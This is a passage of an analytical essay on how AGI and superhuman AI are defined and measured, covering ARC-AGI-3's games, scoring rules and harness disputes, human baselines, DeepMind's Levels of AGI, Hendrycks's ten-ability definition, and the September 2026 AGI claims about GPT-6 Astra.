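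When the foundation released the game-based test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, Chollet argued that a truly general AI should not need task-specific human guidance if ordinary people can do the task without help. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that one model scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-made harness, but 0% on an unfamiliar one. A harness is the software around a model that manages its memory and tools. In Chollet's terms, this one added priors that fit only the first game.

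Chollet has also said that a rapid rise in scores on the new test would represent real progress towards general AI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. By his argument, that holds only if developers have not achieved the higher scores by training their systems on large numbers of similar games.

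## ARC-AGI-3: learning efficiency measured against people

ARC-AGI-3 turns Chollet's definition into a test that both people and machines can take. His formula requires counting bits of relevant experience, which nobody can do, so the test counts actions instead. On this view, a player who beats an unfamiliar game in fewer actions has learned it more efficiently.

### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation's technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 games, each with several levels. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player isn't told what the keys do or how to win. Nothing happens until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

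Like Chollet's grid puzzles, the games assume only core knowledge. They contain no letters, numbers or pictures of real things, and no conventions such as green for "go". The foundation also tries to make each game new. It checks this using program length, which the formal definitions also use. If one program can solve two games and is at most half as long as two separate solutions combined, the games are probably too similar.

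Anyone can play 25 of the games. The foundation uses another 55, which it calls "semi-private", to test commercial models, which means sending the games to the companies' servers. It keeps the last 55 for its own competition.

### What people did

The foundation paid members of the public in San Francisco to play in 90-minute sessions. About ten people tried each game once, without instructions. A game qualified if at least two of them finished every level.

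ARC Prize's claim that people can solve 100% of the games means that at least one person solved each game, not that most people did. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for the 25 public games. All ten players finished the easiest game, but only two of 14 finished one of the hardest. Across all 25 games, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) succeeded.

The human baseline for each level is the median player among those who completed it, or the slower of the middle two if their number is even. In the game that two of 14 people finished, the baseline for the last level is therefore the slower of those two. An AI that matches this "median human" has done better than the 12 people who did not finish.

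### The scoring rule

If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the AI completes it in *a* actions, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the score as

level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

If the baseline is 10 actions, an AI that takes 10 scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. In official runs, the last AI would score zero, because the foundation saves money by stopping an AI once it has used five times the baseline. Squaring the ratio of baseline actions to the AI's actions makes it hard to score well by trying everything.

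Each level is weighted by its number, so the fifth level of a game counts five times as much as the first. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. In a five-level game, an AI that completes the first four levels but fails the fifth therefore gets at most 10/15, or 67%. The overall score is the average over all games.

The scoring rule has changed once. At launch in March 2026, the baseline was the second-best human player and the maximum score for a level was 100%. The foundation changed both in April because it had found a level where an unlucky early choice could make the lowest number of actions impossible to achieve, and because players who were far ahead of the baseline on almost every level could still lose points for doing poorly on one. The changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

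Because of the higher maximum, an AI can score 100% without matching the baseline on every level, although ARC Prize says that a 100% score means it has matched or beaten the baseline on all of them. In a five-level game, for example, an AI that scored 1.15 on the first four levels and 0.70 on the last would have a weighted average of exactly 100%, despite using about 20% more actions than the baseline on the last and hardest level.

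### Actions as a measure of learning

Counting actions combines those used to find out how a game works with those used to carry out the solution. Suppose a level takes 50 actions for someone who knows what to do, and a typical person uses 10 more to explore. An AI that explores for 20 actions scores 73%, although it needed twice as much exploration. If the solution takes only five actions and the amount of exploration stays the same, the AI scores 36%. The foundation has estimated the shortest solutions, so it could subtract their lengths and compare exploration alone.

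The score, which is based on a count of actions, also doesn't account for what a player knew beforehand. Chollet's formula would give a lower score to a system that had practised on a million similar games. To limit the advantage of prior practice, the test relies on new games, secrecy and the foundation's refusal to give official scores to systems prepared for it.

The score also doesn't count thinking, so a model can imagine thousands of moves before making one that counts. ARC Prize partly makes up for this by reporting the cost of each run. The most successful run described in its post *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* cost $18,817, or about $340 a game. The same post estimates that a human brain uses less than a tenth of a cent of electricity per game, but this compares the retail price of a service with the cost of energy alone. A closer comparison is with the people in the study,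 who were paid less than $20 a game. The AI still cost more than 15 times as much.

### From under 1% to 100%

When the test came out in March, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. Scores then rose quickly. The table combines figures from ARC Prize's *Results* with later figures for the standard harness from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

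| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard harness is ARC Prize's own minimal software, which is the same for every company's models and lets a model select notes to carry forward. A provider's adapter uses that provider's own way of managing memory. ARC Prize doesn't specify in its list of results which harness produced each score, but the 97.7% for Fable 5.2 is presumably from an adapter.

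With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize reports that Astra wrote down each game's rules as short logical statements and invented a shorthand for tracking the pieces and planning moves. This looks like building a model of an unfamiliar world and then using it, which is what the test was meant to reward.

The test is saturated only for the strongest models. Among other models released in the autumn, Grok 4.7 scored 10.1% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 3.3%, far below the leaders.

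### Two settings

The argument about harnesses began before Astra. On July 29, OpenAI published an explanation of GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

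OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. "Retained reasoning" keeps the model's earlier thinking, and "compaction" summarises a long record instead of cutting it off. On the public games, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48% on these games. That average is far below 100% because many people failed to finish, and unfinished levels score zero.

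Astra's results fit OpenAI's explanation, since a model that remembers what it has worked out needs less reasoning before each move. With the standard harness, Astra scored 38.6% at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% at the maximum. With the adapter, effort made almost no difference. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to none.

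More reasoning also reduced the cost of the standard runs, from $48,090 at medium effort to $26,098 at maximum effort, because Astra needed fewer moves when it used more reasoning for each one.

### Why ARC Prize wanted a common harness

A harness can contain the answers. To show this, the foundation released one that replays moves people had made and scores 100% on the public games. Less obviously, designers can build in strategies that suit this kind of game, so that the score partly measures the designers' intelligence.

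The foundation wanted official scores to reflect the conditions of a person's first visit to its testing centre, without preparation or outside help. It also predicted in *ARC-AGI-3* that models would incorporate the best general ideas from harnesses. For example, outside researchers first applied step-by-step reasoning to GPT-3, and OpenAI later built it into o1.

These are good reasons to exclude a harness full of game strategies, but weaker reasons to exclude memory, because OpenAI's settings contain nothing about the games and any developer can use them for other work. According to The Decoder, Chollet responded that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but an acceptable one if testers clearly report the settings and the cost. Since September, ARC Prize has published results for both harnesses, which "answer different evaluation questions",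 according to its testing policy.

### The model or the whole system

Under the formal definitions, a language model that loses its reasoning after every move and the same model with its reasoning preserved are different agents with separate scores, because they follow different rules. But companies usually sell or describe the model, and people read the score as a fact about the model.

The choice of harness can reverse a ranking. Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by 81.2% to 70.3% with the standard harness, but Astra leads by 100% to 97.7% with the adapters. The standard harness puts every model under the same conditions but may still favor some models, since a model that has trained with its reasoning preserved may lose more when it isn't.

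The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because the human players remembered their earlier thoughts. A person who forgot them after each move would probably do badly too. The standard harness is more informative about how well a model works with only the notes it decides to keep.

TNW notes that the like-for-like comparison is GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 62.7%, an enormous jump in two months. Many people instead compare Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, but that higher score comes from the adapter, while Sol's comes from the standard harness.

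Some of the remaining difference between July's models and September's may also come from software. Strands Agents reports that Claude Opus 5 completed every level and scored 99.95% with its open-source harness, up from 30.16%. If so, a model released in July already had most of the necessary ability, but ARC Prize's harness prevented the model from using it. The result is weaker evidence if it comes from the public games, because a harness designer can study their solutions beforehand, which should be impossible with the private games.

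### How far the gains extend

The foundation suspects that developers, deliberately or not, trained their models on huge numbers of puzzles resembling its two earlier tests. In one case, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the tests' code for colours, in which 3 stands for green, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the test. A model can generate similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. Developers could use the same method for ARC-AGI-3 with invented games.

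The foundation's competition shows how much preparation can achieve, because entrants build systems specifically for these games. The winning entry in a 2025 trial contest scored 12.58%. According to Faisal, the 2026 winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56% with a system that anyone can run offline. That is slightly above GPT-6.2 Astra's score with the standard harness, though the two were tested on different games and under different conditions. The competition system probably can't do most of the other things Astra can.

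GPT-6 Astra had mixed results on other tests at its release. TNW reports that it scored 61 on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, the same as the model it replaced. It made up far fewer answers on a test of knowledge and did better on long pieces of professional work, but it did worse on scientific programming and on reasoning about long documents. These results show that a jump of 55 points on ARC-AGI-3 need not bring a similar jump elsewhere. They don't show that Astra improved only at games, because an index that averages many abilities can hide a large gain in one of them.

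Leaks could also explain high scores. The companies agree not to keep the semi-private games, but ARC Prize accepts that some leakage is possible over time. It checks for leaks by comparing scores on the public and semi-private games. That comparison is hard to interpret at present because ARC Prize's technical report says the private games are much harder than the public ones, while its testing policy says the public games are harder than the semi-private ones.

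### What a saturated score shows

ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalization and a "step-function change" in what leading models can do. It thinks Astra met the test's standard by working out how an unfamiliar world operates and reaching a goal there efficiently, without instructions. It doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence, and said at the launch that a saturated score would not prove this.

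Its reason is that the games are narrow. They have fixed rules, no element of chance and a definite way to win, which is much less true of the world outside them. The foundation defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Success on a few dozen grid games is evidence about only a small part of those skills.

ARC Prize also uses a more practical standard for general intelligence, which one of its leaders described in Scientific American's *AI’s Achilles Heel*. AI will have reached it when nobody can come up with problems that people can solve and AI cannot. By that standard, a saturated test is a reason to look for a harder one. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will focus on tasks that require people to come up with new ideas, not just use known ones.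 Setting a human baseline for such tasks may be harder, since ordinary people can learn a new game in ten minutes but seldom invent something in that time.

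## What "human-level" means, and whether the definitions can detect it

ARC Prize could compare machines with people because it paid people to play the same games. Universal intelligence has no such baseline. Its scores run from 0 to 1, but nobody knows what a person would score, and Legg and Hutter say it may not be high.

A modest human score would not be surprising. People are good at handling objects, reading faces and talking, but environments that involve these things need long programs, so each gets very little weight. When Insa-Cabrera and colleagues gave a simple test to people and to Q-learning, the program's average was slightly higher. If the human average had been the threshold for human-level intelligence, Q-learning would have met it using only a small table of numbers.

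The human score also changes with the reference machine. On Hibbard's machine that favours chess, the score would depend almost entirely on how well people play chess.

### Equal scores, different agents

Suppose everyone agreed on a reference machine and found that people score 0.4. A machine that also scored 0.4 might still perform nothing like a person. The "mixture agents" of Alexander and colleagues make this easy to see. At the start of each environment, a mixture agent picks one of several agents by lottery and acts as that agent from then on. Its expected reward in every environment is the average of the agents' expected rewards, weighted by their chances in the lottery. The same is therefore true of its universal intelligence:

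Υ(mixture) = w₁ · Υ(π₁) + w₂ · Υ(π₂) + …

Suppose a person scores 0.4, a brilliant agent scores 0.5 and a nearly useless one scores 0.1. A mixture that acts as the brilliant agent with probability 0.75, and otherwise as the useless one, scores 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.4, the same as the person. But in any one environment it acts either as an agent that is better than a person overall or as one that is much worse. Changing the probability gives any score between 0.1 and 0.5, so some mixture of the two agents can exactly match any human score in that range.

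The proof has to get around a technical obstacle. In the formal theory an agent is only a rule from histories to actions, so it has nowhere to store the result of a lottery. The mixture therefore uses its own past actions as a record. After a history h, it takes action a with probability

[ w₁ · P₁(h, a) + w₂ · P₂(h, a) + … ] / [ w₁ · P₁(h) + w₂ · P₂(h) + … ]

where P₁(h) is the probability that the first agent would have taken all the actions in h, and P₁(h, a) is the probability that it would also take a next. Suppose one agent always presses left and has a weight of 3/4, and the other always presses right. The mixture presses left on the first turn with probability 3/4. If it does, only the first agent could have made that move, so the mixture presses left forever.

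The result holds for every measure that adds up weighted rewards over environments, so giving real environments more weight doesn't help. Separate scores for each environment may not expose the mixture, because it earns the weighted average in each one. Repeated trials would expose it by showing how much its results vary. This variation matters in practice, because a hospital would not consider a surgeon who botches every fourth operation equivalent to a consistent one with the same average.

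Agents can also be uneven across tasks. A person who scores 0.6 on each of 100 equally weighted tasks has the same average as an agent that scores 1 on 60 of them, where it beats 99% of skilled adults, and 0 on the other 40. Current AI systems resemble the uneven agent more than the person, so any useful definition of "human-level" needs a rule for such cases.

### The employment test

Nils Nilsson, an early leader in AI, proposed a standard based on jobs. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) quotes his 2005 claim that human-level AI would imply that "most of the tasks that humans perform for pay could be automated." Nilsson wanted one system that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs, rather than a collection of special-purpose programs.

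Nilsson called the standard the employment test. At first it required programs to perform the jobs that people ordinarily do. According to MIRI, Nilsson then relaxed it so that a machine only has to be able to automate those jobs, whether or not anyone uses it to do so. One reason was that many of today's jobs will probably disappear, as making buggy whips did.

Counting tasks and counting jobs give very different results. The uneven agent can do 60% of the tasks on its list. But if each job requires ten different tasks drawn at random from that list, the agent can complete fewer than one job in 200.

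To make the test practical, MIRI suggested listing economically important jobs and giving machines the vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving exams for a US commercial driver's license. It admitted that this is a bit unfair, because probably no single person could pass them all, but argued that many unusually skilled people could pass nearly all of them if they had a lifetime to train for each. The employment test therefore compares a machine with what people could learn to do, not with what any one person can do.

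The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is the closest thing to a working version for one kind of work. It gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for and measures how often judges rate the result at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

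A score of 100% on this index would be well above the human level. If two equally good professionals did the same projects, judges would rate each one's work at least as good as the other's somewhat more than half the time, depending on how often they called a tie. So 41.3% may be closer to the level of a typical freelancer than it looks. But an agent could also reach 41.3% by doing excellent work on some kinds of project and failing at all the others, and no client would regard that agent as a typical freelancer. Freelance projects also leave out physical work, and most are too self-contained to show whether an agent could hold a job for a year.

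*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), recommends tests of real work for predicting economic effects and deciding where to use a system. It also recommends separate tests of mental abilities, because they can help explain why a system fails.

### Levels of AGI

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the usual name for AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. In 2023 Google DeepMind proposed dividing the path towards it into levels. *Levels of AGI*, by Morris and colleagues, treats how well a system performs and how broad its abilities are as separate questions. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), the main levels are:

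- **Competent:** at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults.
- **Expert:** at least the 90th percentile.
- **Virtuoso:** at least the 99th percentile.
- **Superhuman:** better than all humans.

A system is either narrow or general, and a general one has to reach the percentile on most tasks. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) lists Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo as "Virtuoso Narrow AI" in its version of the table. The general systems of 2024 reached only "Emerging", the level below Competent.

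Read literally, the rule makes the uneven agent a Virtuoso AGI, because it beats 99% of skilled adults on 60 tasks out of 100. An agent at the 55th percentile on all 100 tasks would be only Competent, two levels lower, although it has no gaps. The result also depends on which tasks are on the list. If someone added 30 tasks that the uneven agent couldn't do, it would succeed on only 60 of 130 tasks, or 46%, and would no longer count as general at any level.

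Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to classifying systems as either "narrow" or "general". *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that they instead propose five degrees of generality, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied those tasks are. This would distinguish an agent that can do 60% of tasks from one that can do 95%, but someone still has to draw up the list of tasks.

The comparison with "skilled adults" also makes the standard higher than it sounds. A Competent AGI has to match the median translator at translation, the median accountant at accounting and the median electrician at diagnosing faults. No person would qualify, because nobody can do this across most skilled work.

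### Ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The definition uses a fixed list of ten abilities instead of averaging over an open-ended list of tasks. The list comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built by analysing which mental tests people tend to do well on together. Each ability is worth 10%, and only a total of 100% counts as AGI.

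| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

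Each ability is divided into narrower skills. In on-the-spot reasoning, for example, finding the rule behind a pattern is worth 4%, deduction 2%, working out what other people know or believe 2%, planning 1%, and adapting to a rule the tester never states 1%. GPT-5 got half the marks for finding rules and none for adapting. Both models scored zero for storing memories, which includes recalling yesterday's conversation or a format the user asked for earlier in the week.

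The cap on each ability stops an agent from making up for weak abilities by excelling at others. If the uneven agent had full marks in six abilities and none in four, it would score 60%, and getting even better at the six wouldn't raise its score. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* supports the fixed list for a similar reason, since nobody can pick a favourable subset after seeing the results. But it notes that the definition doesn't specify whether a system may rely on a person to prompt it at each step.

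A total below 100% still hides unevenness. An agent with 6% in every ability scores 60%, and so does one with 10% in six abilities and zero in four. Multiplying the ten scores instead of adding them would give GPT-5 a zero overall because its memory score is zero, however well it did on the other abilities. The list of ten scores is more informative than their sum or product.

A well-educated adult probably would not score 100%. The sample questions ask for the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the solution to a calculus problem, and few people could answer all three. A deaf professor could lose 10% for auditory processing and another 2% for auditory working memory, but nobody would conclude that the professor lacked human-level intelligence. The list describes what educated people can do collectively more than what any one of them can do, although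 Hendrycks and colleagues say they are not measuring the combined abilities of all educated people.

The project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026. Current models would almost certainly score above 57%, but no published scores seem to show by how much. Updating the table would take some judgment, because the definition describes tasks that anyone can try on a system by hand, and different assessors might award different marks.

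### Which human

Each of these standards compares machines with a different human baseline. Nilsson's uses whoever does the job, Hendrycks's uses a well-educated adult, and DeepMind's levels range from the median skilled adult to the best person alive. ARC Prize's uses the median player among those who finished a level.

An ordinary person is a strange standard for a machine. In *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2021) imagines a customer asking a company's newly announced human-level AI to multiply 317 by 913 and to memorize a phone number. It fails at both, and the company explains that most people can't do these things either. Nobody would build such a machine on purpose, so any real system that reaches human level in its weakest areas will be far above it elsewhere.

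Burnell and colleagues, including Shane Legg, who co-wrote the definition of universal intelligence, deal with this by reporting a profile instead of a total. They divide cognition into ten faculties, which differ from Hendrycks's ten and include attention, learning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and social cognition. The machine and a representative sample of adults with at least a high-school education would do the same tasks, under the same conditions and with the same tools. For each faculty, the profile would show the percentage of the sample that the machine beats.

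They describe three possible results. A system below the median in one or more faculties will probably struggle with some real work. A system above the median in all ten matches at least half the sample. A system at the 99th percentile in all ten matches almost anyone. They don't compare the system with the best score in the sample, because the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to estimate.

The second description is too modest. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. But people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Even if every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a bell curve, only one person in 11 would be above all ten medians. About nine people in ten would therefore fall below the median in at least one faculty, the kind of profile that Burnell and colleagues treat as a weakness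 in a machine.

The profile can still be a good tool, but "above the median in everything" describes an unusually well-rounded person. "Human-level" in the sense of "like some actual person" is a much weaker condition. A machine could meet this condition by matching the profile of one person with large gaps, but it wouldn't satisfy anyone who needed the missing abilities. Adams and colleagues thought that people's abilities vary so much that a detailed measure of human-level AI was "practically impossible", and settled for Nilsson's goal instead.

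Burnell and colleagues have not yet published profiles of real systems. They say that metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition lack good tests, and that systems may have seen the questions in many existing public tests. They also want testers to report how much a system's answers vary when it repeats a task, which would expose a mixture agent.

### Whether people are general

All these standards treat people as the example of general intelligence. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that people are not general at all. Yann LeCun, one of its four authors, has argued this for years. According to the paper, evolution made people good at what mattered for survival, and people feel general because they cannot perceive what they are unable to do. Its example is Magnus Carlsen, who is widely considered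 the greatest chess player ever but is good only by human standards, because a chess program that is not especially hard to write plays far better.

In December 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, the two argued that a brain is general in the same sense as a computer, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have very little of all three, so people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

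Yampolskiy quotes an example from LeCun that shows where the two sides disagree. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. Suppose a surgeon cut them and installed a device that reconnected them in a fixed, scrambled order. LeCun says the brain would never learn to see as well as before, even if this happened in infancy, because it relies on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the picture.

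The scrambling destroys no information. Fibres from neighbouring parts of the eye would still tend to be active together, so one could reconstruct the original order by comparing them in pairs. There are about 500 billion pairs. A person comparing one pair per second from a record of the signals would need about 16,000 years, while a computer comparing a billion per second would need about eight minutes. Hassabis is right that the problem is within human reach if time is unlimited, but no person could ever solve it this way unaided, as LeCun says. They disagree about whether a definition should account for limited resources, much as Legg and Hutter disagree with Wang.

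Yampolskiy sides with LeCun and uses limited time as the test. He considers a task beyond human ability, for practical purposes, if a person would need more than 120 years to learn it and a fast computer can learn it in seconds. He defines an AGI as an agent that can learn anything any other agent can learn, so people are not AGIs, and a machine that only matched people wouldn't be one either.

The Carlsen example is less convincing because it concerns skill at one task rather than the range of tasks people can do. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but can do little else. Someone who plays chess, cooks, raises children and learns Portuguese, all imperfectly, has a breadth that the chess program lacks.

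Goldfeder and colleagues also use their argument to reject other definitions. They call those of Hendrycks and Chollet inconsistent, because those definitions describe human abilities as general. This objection is to the word "general", and whether a machine can do what an educated adult can do is a meaningful question even if educated adults are highly specialised. Goldfeder and colleagues call universal intelligence infeasible, because no finite machine can do well in all computable environments. But Legg and Hutter's formula is a scale, so a machine can have a score on it without reaching the maximum.

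If people aren't general, a machine could score higher than them on a universal scale without being able to replace them. Yampolskiy argues that this may already have happened by 2020. A single agent that combined the AI programs of the time could translate between hundreds of languages, win most games and write poetry. Yampolskiy says this agent would outperform any one person on average across all possible problems, though perhaps not humanity as a whole. Nobody can check this, because the average depends on how much weight each problem is given.

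MIRI had considered a similar combination in 2013, which it called "Kludge AI", and reached the opposite conclusion. MIRI argued that a kludge of narrow programs would be superhuman at a few tasks and terrible at most, and would not necessarily be able to apply what it learned in one area to another. Yampolskiy counts what the combined system can do, while MIRI asks whether it could cope with something its parts were not built for. A sum of rewards can't show whether a system has that ability unless unfamiliar environments carry enough of the weight.

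### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said that people might look back on the model as the point when AGI was created, and added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition, a test or a threshold.

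Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* recalls that Huang had already said in March that AGI was here. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 was then 0.5%. Semafor reported in the spring that the physicist who invented the term AGI agreed with Huang. Whatever standard they had in mind, they thought AI had met it before Astra.

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ..." According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, the company did not formally claim in its launch materials that Astra was AGI. It reported that Astra completed 72.6% of tasks on a test of operating a computer, taking about 40 minutes per task, and 41.4% on a test of automating business workflows. These are large advances in autonomy, but the percentages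 don't show how people would have done on the same tasks.

| Standard | Evidence about GPT-6 Astra | Does it meet the standard? |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the human score for universal intelligence | Nobody knows either score | Impossible to tell |
| Employment test and OpenAI's Charter | About 21% on the Remote Labor Index | Probably not |
| Levels of AGI, Competent | No comparison with skilled adults across most tasks | Not shown |
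| Hendrycks and colleagues | No published score | Not shown |
| Above the human median in all ten faculties | No published profile, and several tests don't exist | Not shown |
| Yampolskiy: able to learn anything that any agent can | Would have to surpass every other system at learning | No |

Astra's efficient play on ARC-AGI-3 is the strongest evidence for the claims, though it supports human-level learning only in a narrow set of games. The index of freelance work is the strongest evidence against them, because a system that outperformed people at most valuable work should score higher than 21%. By November, Fable 5.2 had come much closer to that standard, although it received less publicity.

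The way companies report results can also hide failures. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, noticed that OpenAI changed several of Astra's published figures around the launch. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that they attributed the changes to rerunning tests with slightly different prompts or software to find the best score. An unreliable system gains most from this practice. The mixture agent that is brilliant three times in four would look brilliant 99.6% of the time if a tester ran it four times and reported only the best run.

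A claim must also make clear which system it is about. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced that an internal model stronger than Astra had solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Astra formalized and verified the proof. AGI Society notes that Astra can't necessarily do everything that several systems can do between them. Likewise, no one person can do everything that people can do collectively.

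Some researchers think the claims came years late. Musser interviewed one of them, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, for the Scientific American article *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Agüera y Arcas says that AGI arrived with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but could attempt almost anything a user asked. On this view, generality doesn't depend on skill or on reaching the human level. Joscha Bach, another AI researcher, says that today's systems don't qualify because a truly intelligent one would learn better than people do from much less text, a standard close to Chollet's.

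## What "superhuman" means, and whether the definitions can detect it

People use "superhuman" to mean at least three things. The weakest claim is that a machine beats the best person at one task, as Deep Blue did at chess. A stronger claim is that it beats the best person at nearly every task, roughly what the top level in Google DeepMind's scheme requires of a general system. The strongest is that it beats humanity working together, with all its specialists, laboratories and libraries.

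A machine can be far better than any one person without being better than a group. Suppose the best mathematician has a 1% chance of solving some problem within a year, and a machine has a 50% chance. If 69 equally good mathematicians work on it independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is also 50%. A thousand of them would almost certainly solve it. Real mathematicians share ideas and blind spots, so their chances aren't independent, but beating every expert separately is still much easier than beating them all at once. Machines can work in groups too, so anyone who compares a machine with humanity has to specify how many copies of the machine may run.

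### Room at the top of the scale

The universal intelligence scale extends past human level, up to the score of AIXI, the ideal agent that nobody can build. The formula can also treat humanity as one agent, since eight billion people could in principle agree on each action. A machine would then be superhuman in the strongest sense if it scored higher than humanity.

Nobody can calculate either score, though, and the skills people have in mind when they call a machine superhuman barely count in the formula. Chess has so little weight that going from hopeless to unbeatable at it hardly changes the score. Even a machine that is better than people at nearly everything they do might not score higher. Suppose all human tasks together have a weight of one millionth. A machine with full marks on all of them gains at most a millionth over people, and it would lose far more by averaging 0.001 less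 in the simple environments that make up the rest of the sum.

The formula also doesn't count thinking time, which removes much of humanity's advantage over a single person. The environment doesn't change until the agent acts, so someone who could think for 1,000 years before every move would have time to do the work of 1,000 people thinking for a year.

Goertzel's pragmatic general intelligence gives human tasks much more weight, so skill at them counts. But the maximum reward is still 1, so if the task is to beat people at chess, two programs that always win get the same reward, even if one of them always beats the other.

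### Ceilings in human-based scores

Scores that use a human baseline usually stop rising soon after a machine passes it. On ARC-AGI-3, an AI that needs half as many actions as the human baseline on every level and one that needs a hundredth as many both score 100%. The score uses the squared ratio of human to AI actions, which is 4 for the first AI and 10,000 for the second, but it is capped. Removing the cap would help only on levels where the human baseline can be beaten by a wide margin. If the baseline is 60 actions and the shortest solution takes 50, even a perfect player has a squared ratio of only 1.44.

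Other tests have the same limit, in that they can show that a machine has passed a human standard but not by how much. Hendrycks and colleagues cap each ability's contribution to the total score at 10%. The Remote Labor Index gives an animation slightly better than a professional's the same credit as a vastly better one. A percentile can't rise any further once the machine beats everyone in the sample.

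Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency has no explicit cap, but a machine can't score much higher on it than a quick human learner. A machine with the same priors as a person has to get the same missing information from the examples. If the person needs to see each example five times, the machine can learn from about a fifth as much experience, but not reliably from less. Limiting the scope to human tasks also excludes the tasks on which a superhuman machine would differ most from people.

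Dividing success by resources can rank a capable but costly machine below a person. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored about 0.3 percentage points per dollar. The average tester scored an estimated 48% for less than $20 a game, or at least 2.4 points per dollar. By that measure the average tester is about eight times as intelligent as Astra, although Astra's score was twice as high. The measure can also rank a group below its members. The 69 mathematicians are 50 times as likely as one of them to solve their problem but use 69 times as much labour, so the group scores lower than each member, and humanity as a whole would be easier to surpass than a single person.

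### The Epoch Capabilities Index

One way to avoid a human ceiling is to compare machines with each other. Chess ratings work like this. The Elo system converts the difference between two players' ratings, S, into a chance of winning:

P(A beats B) = 1 / [1 + 10^((S_B − S_A)/400)]

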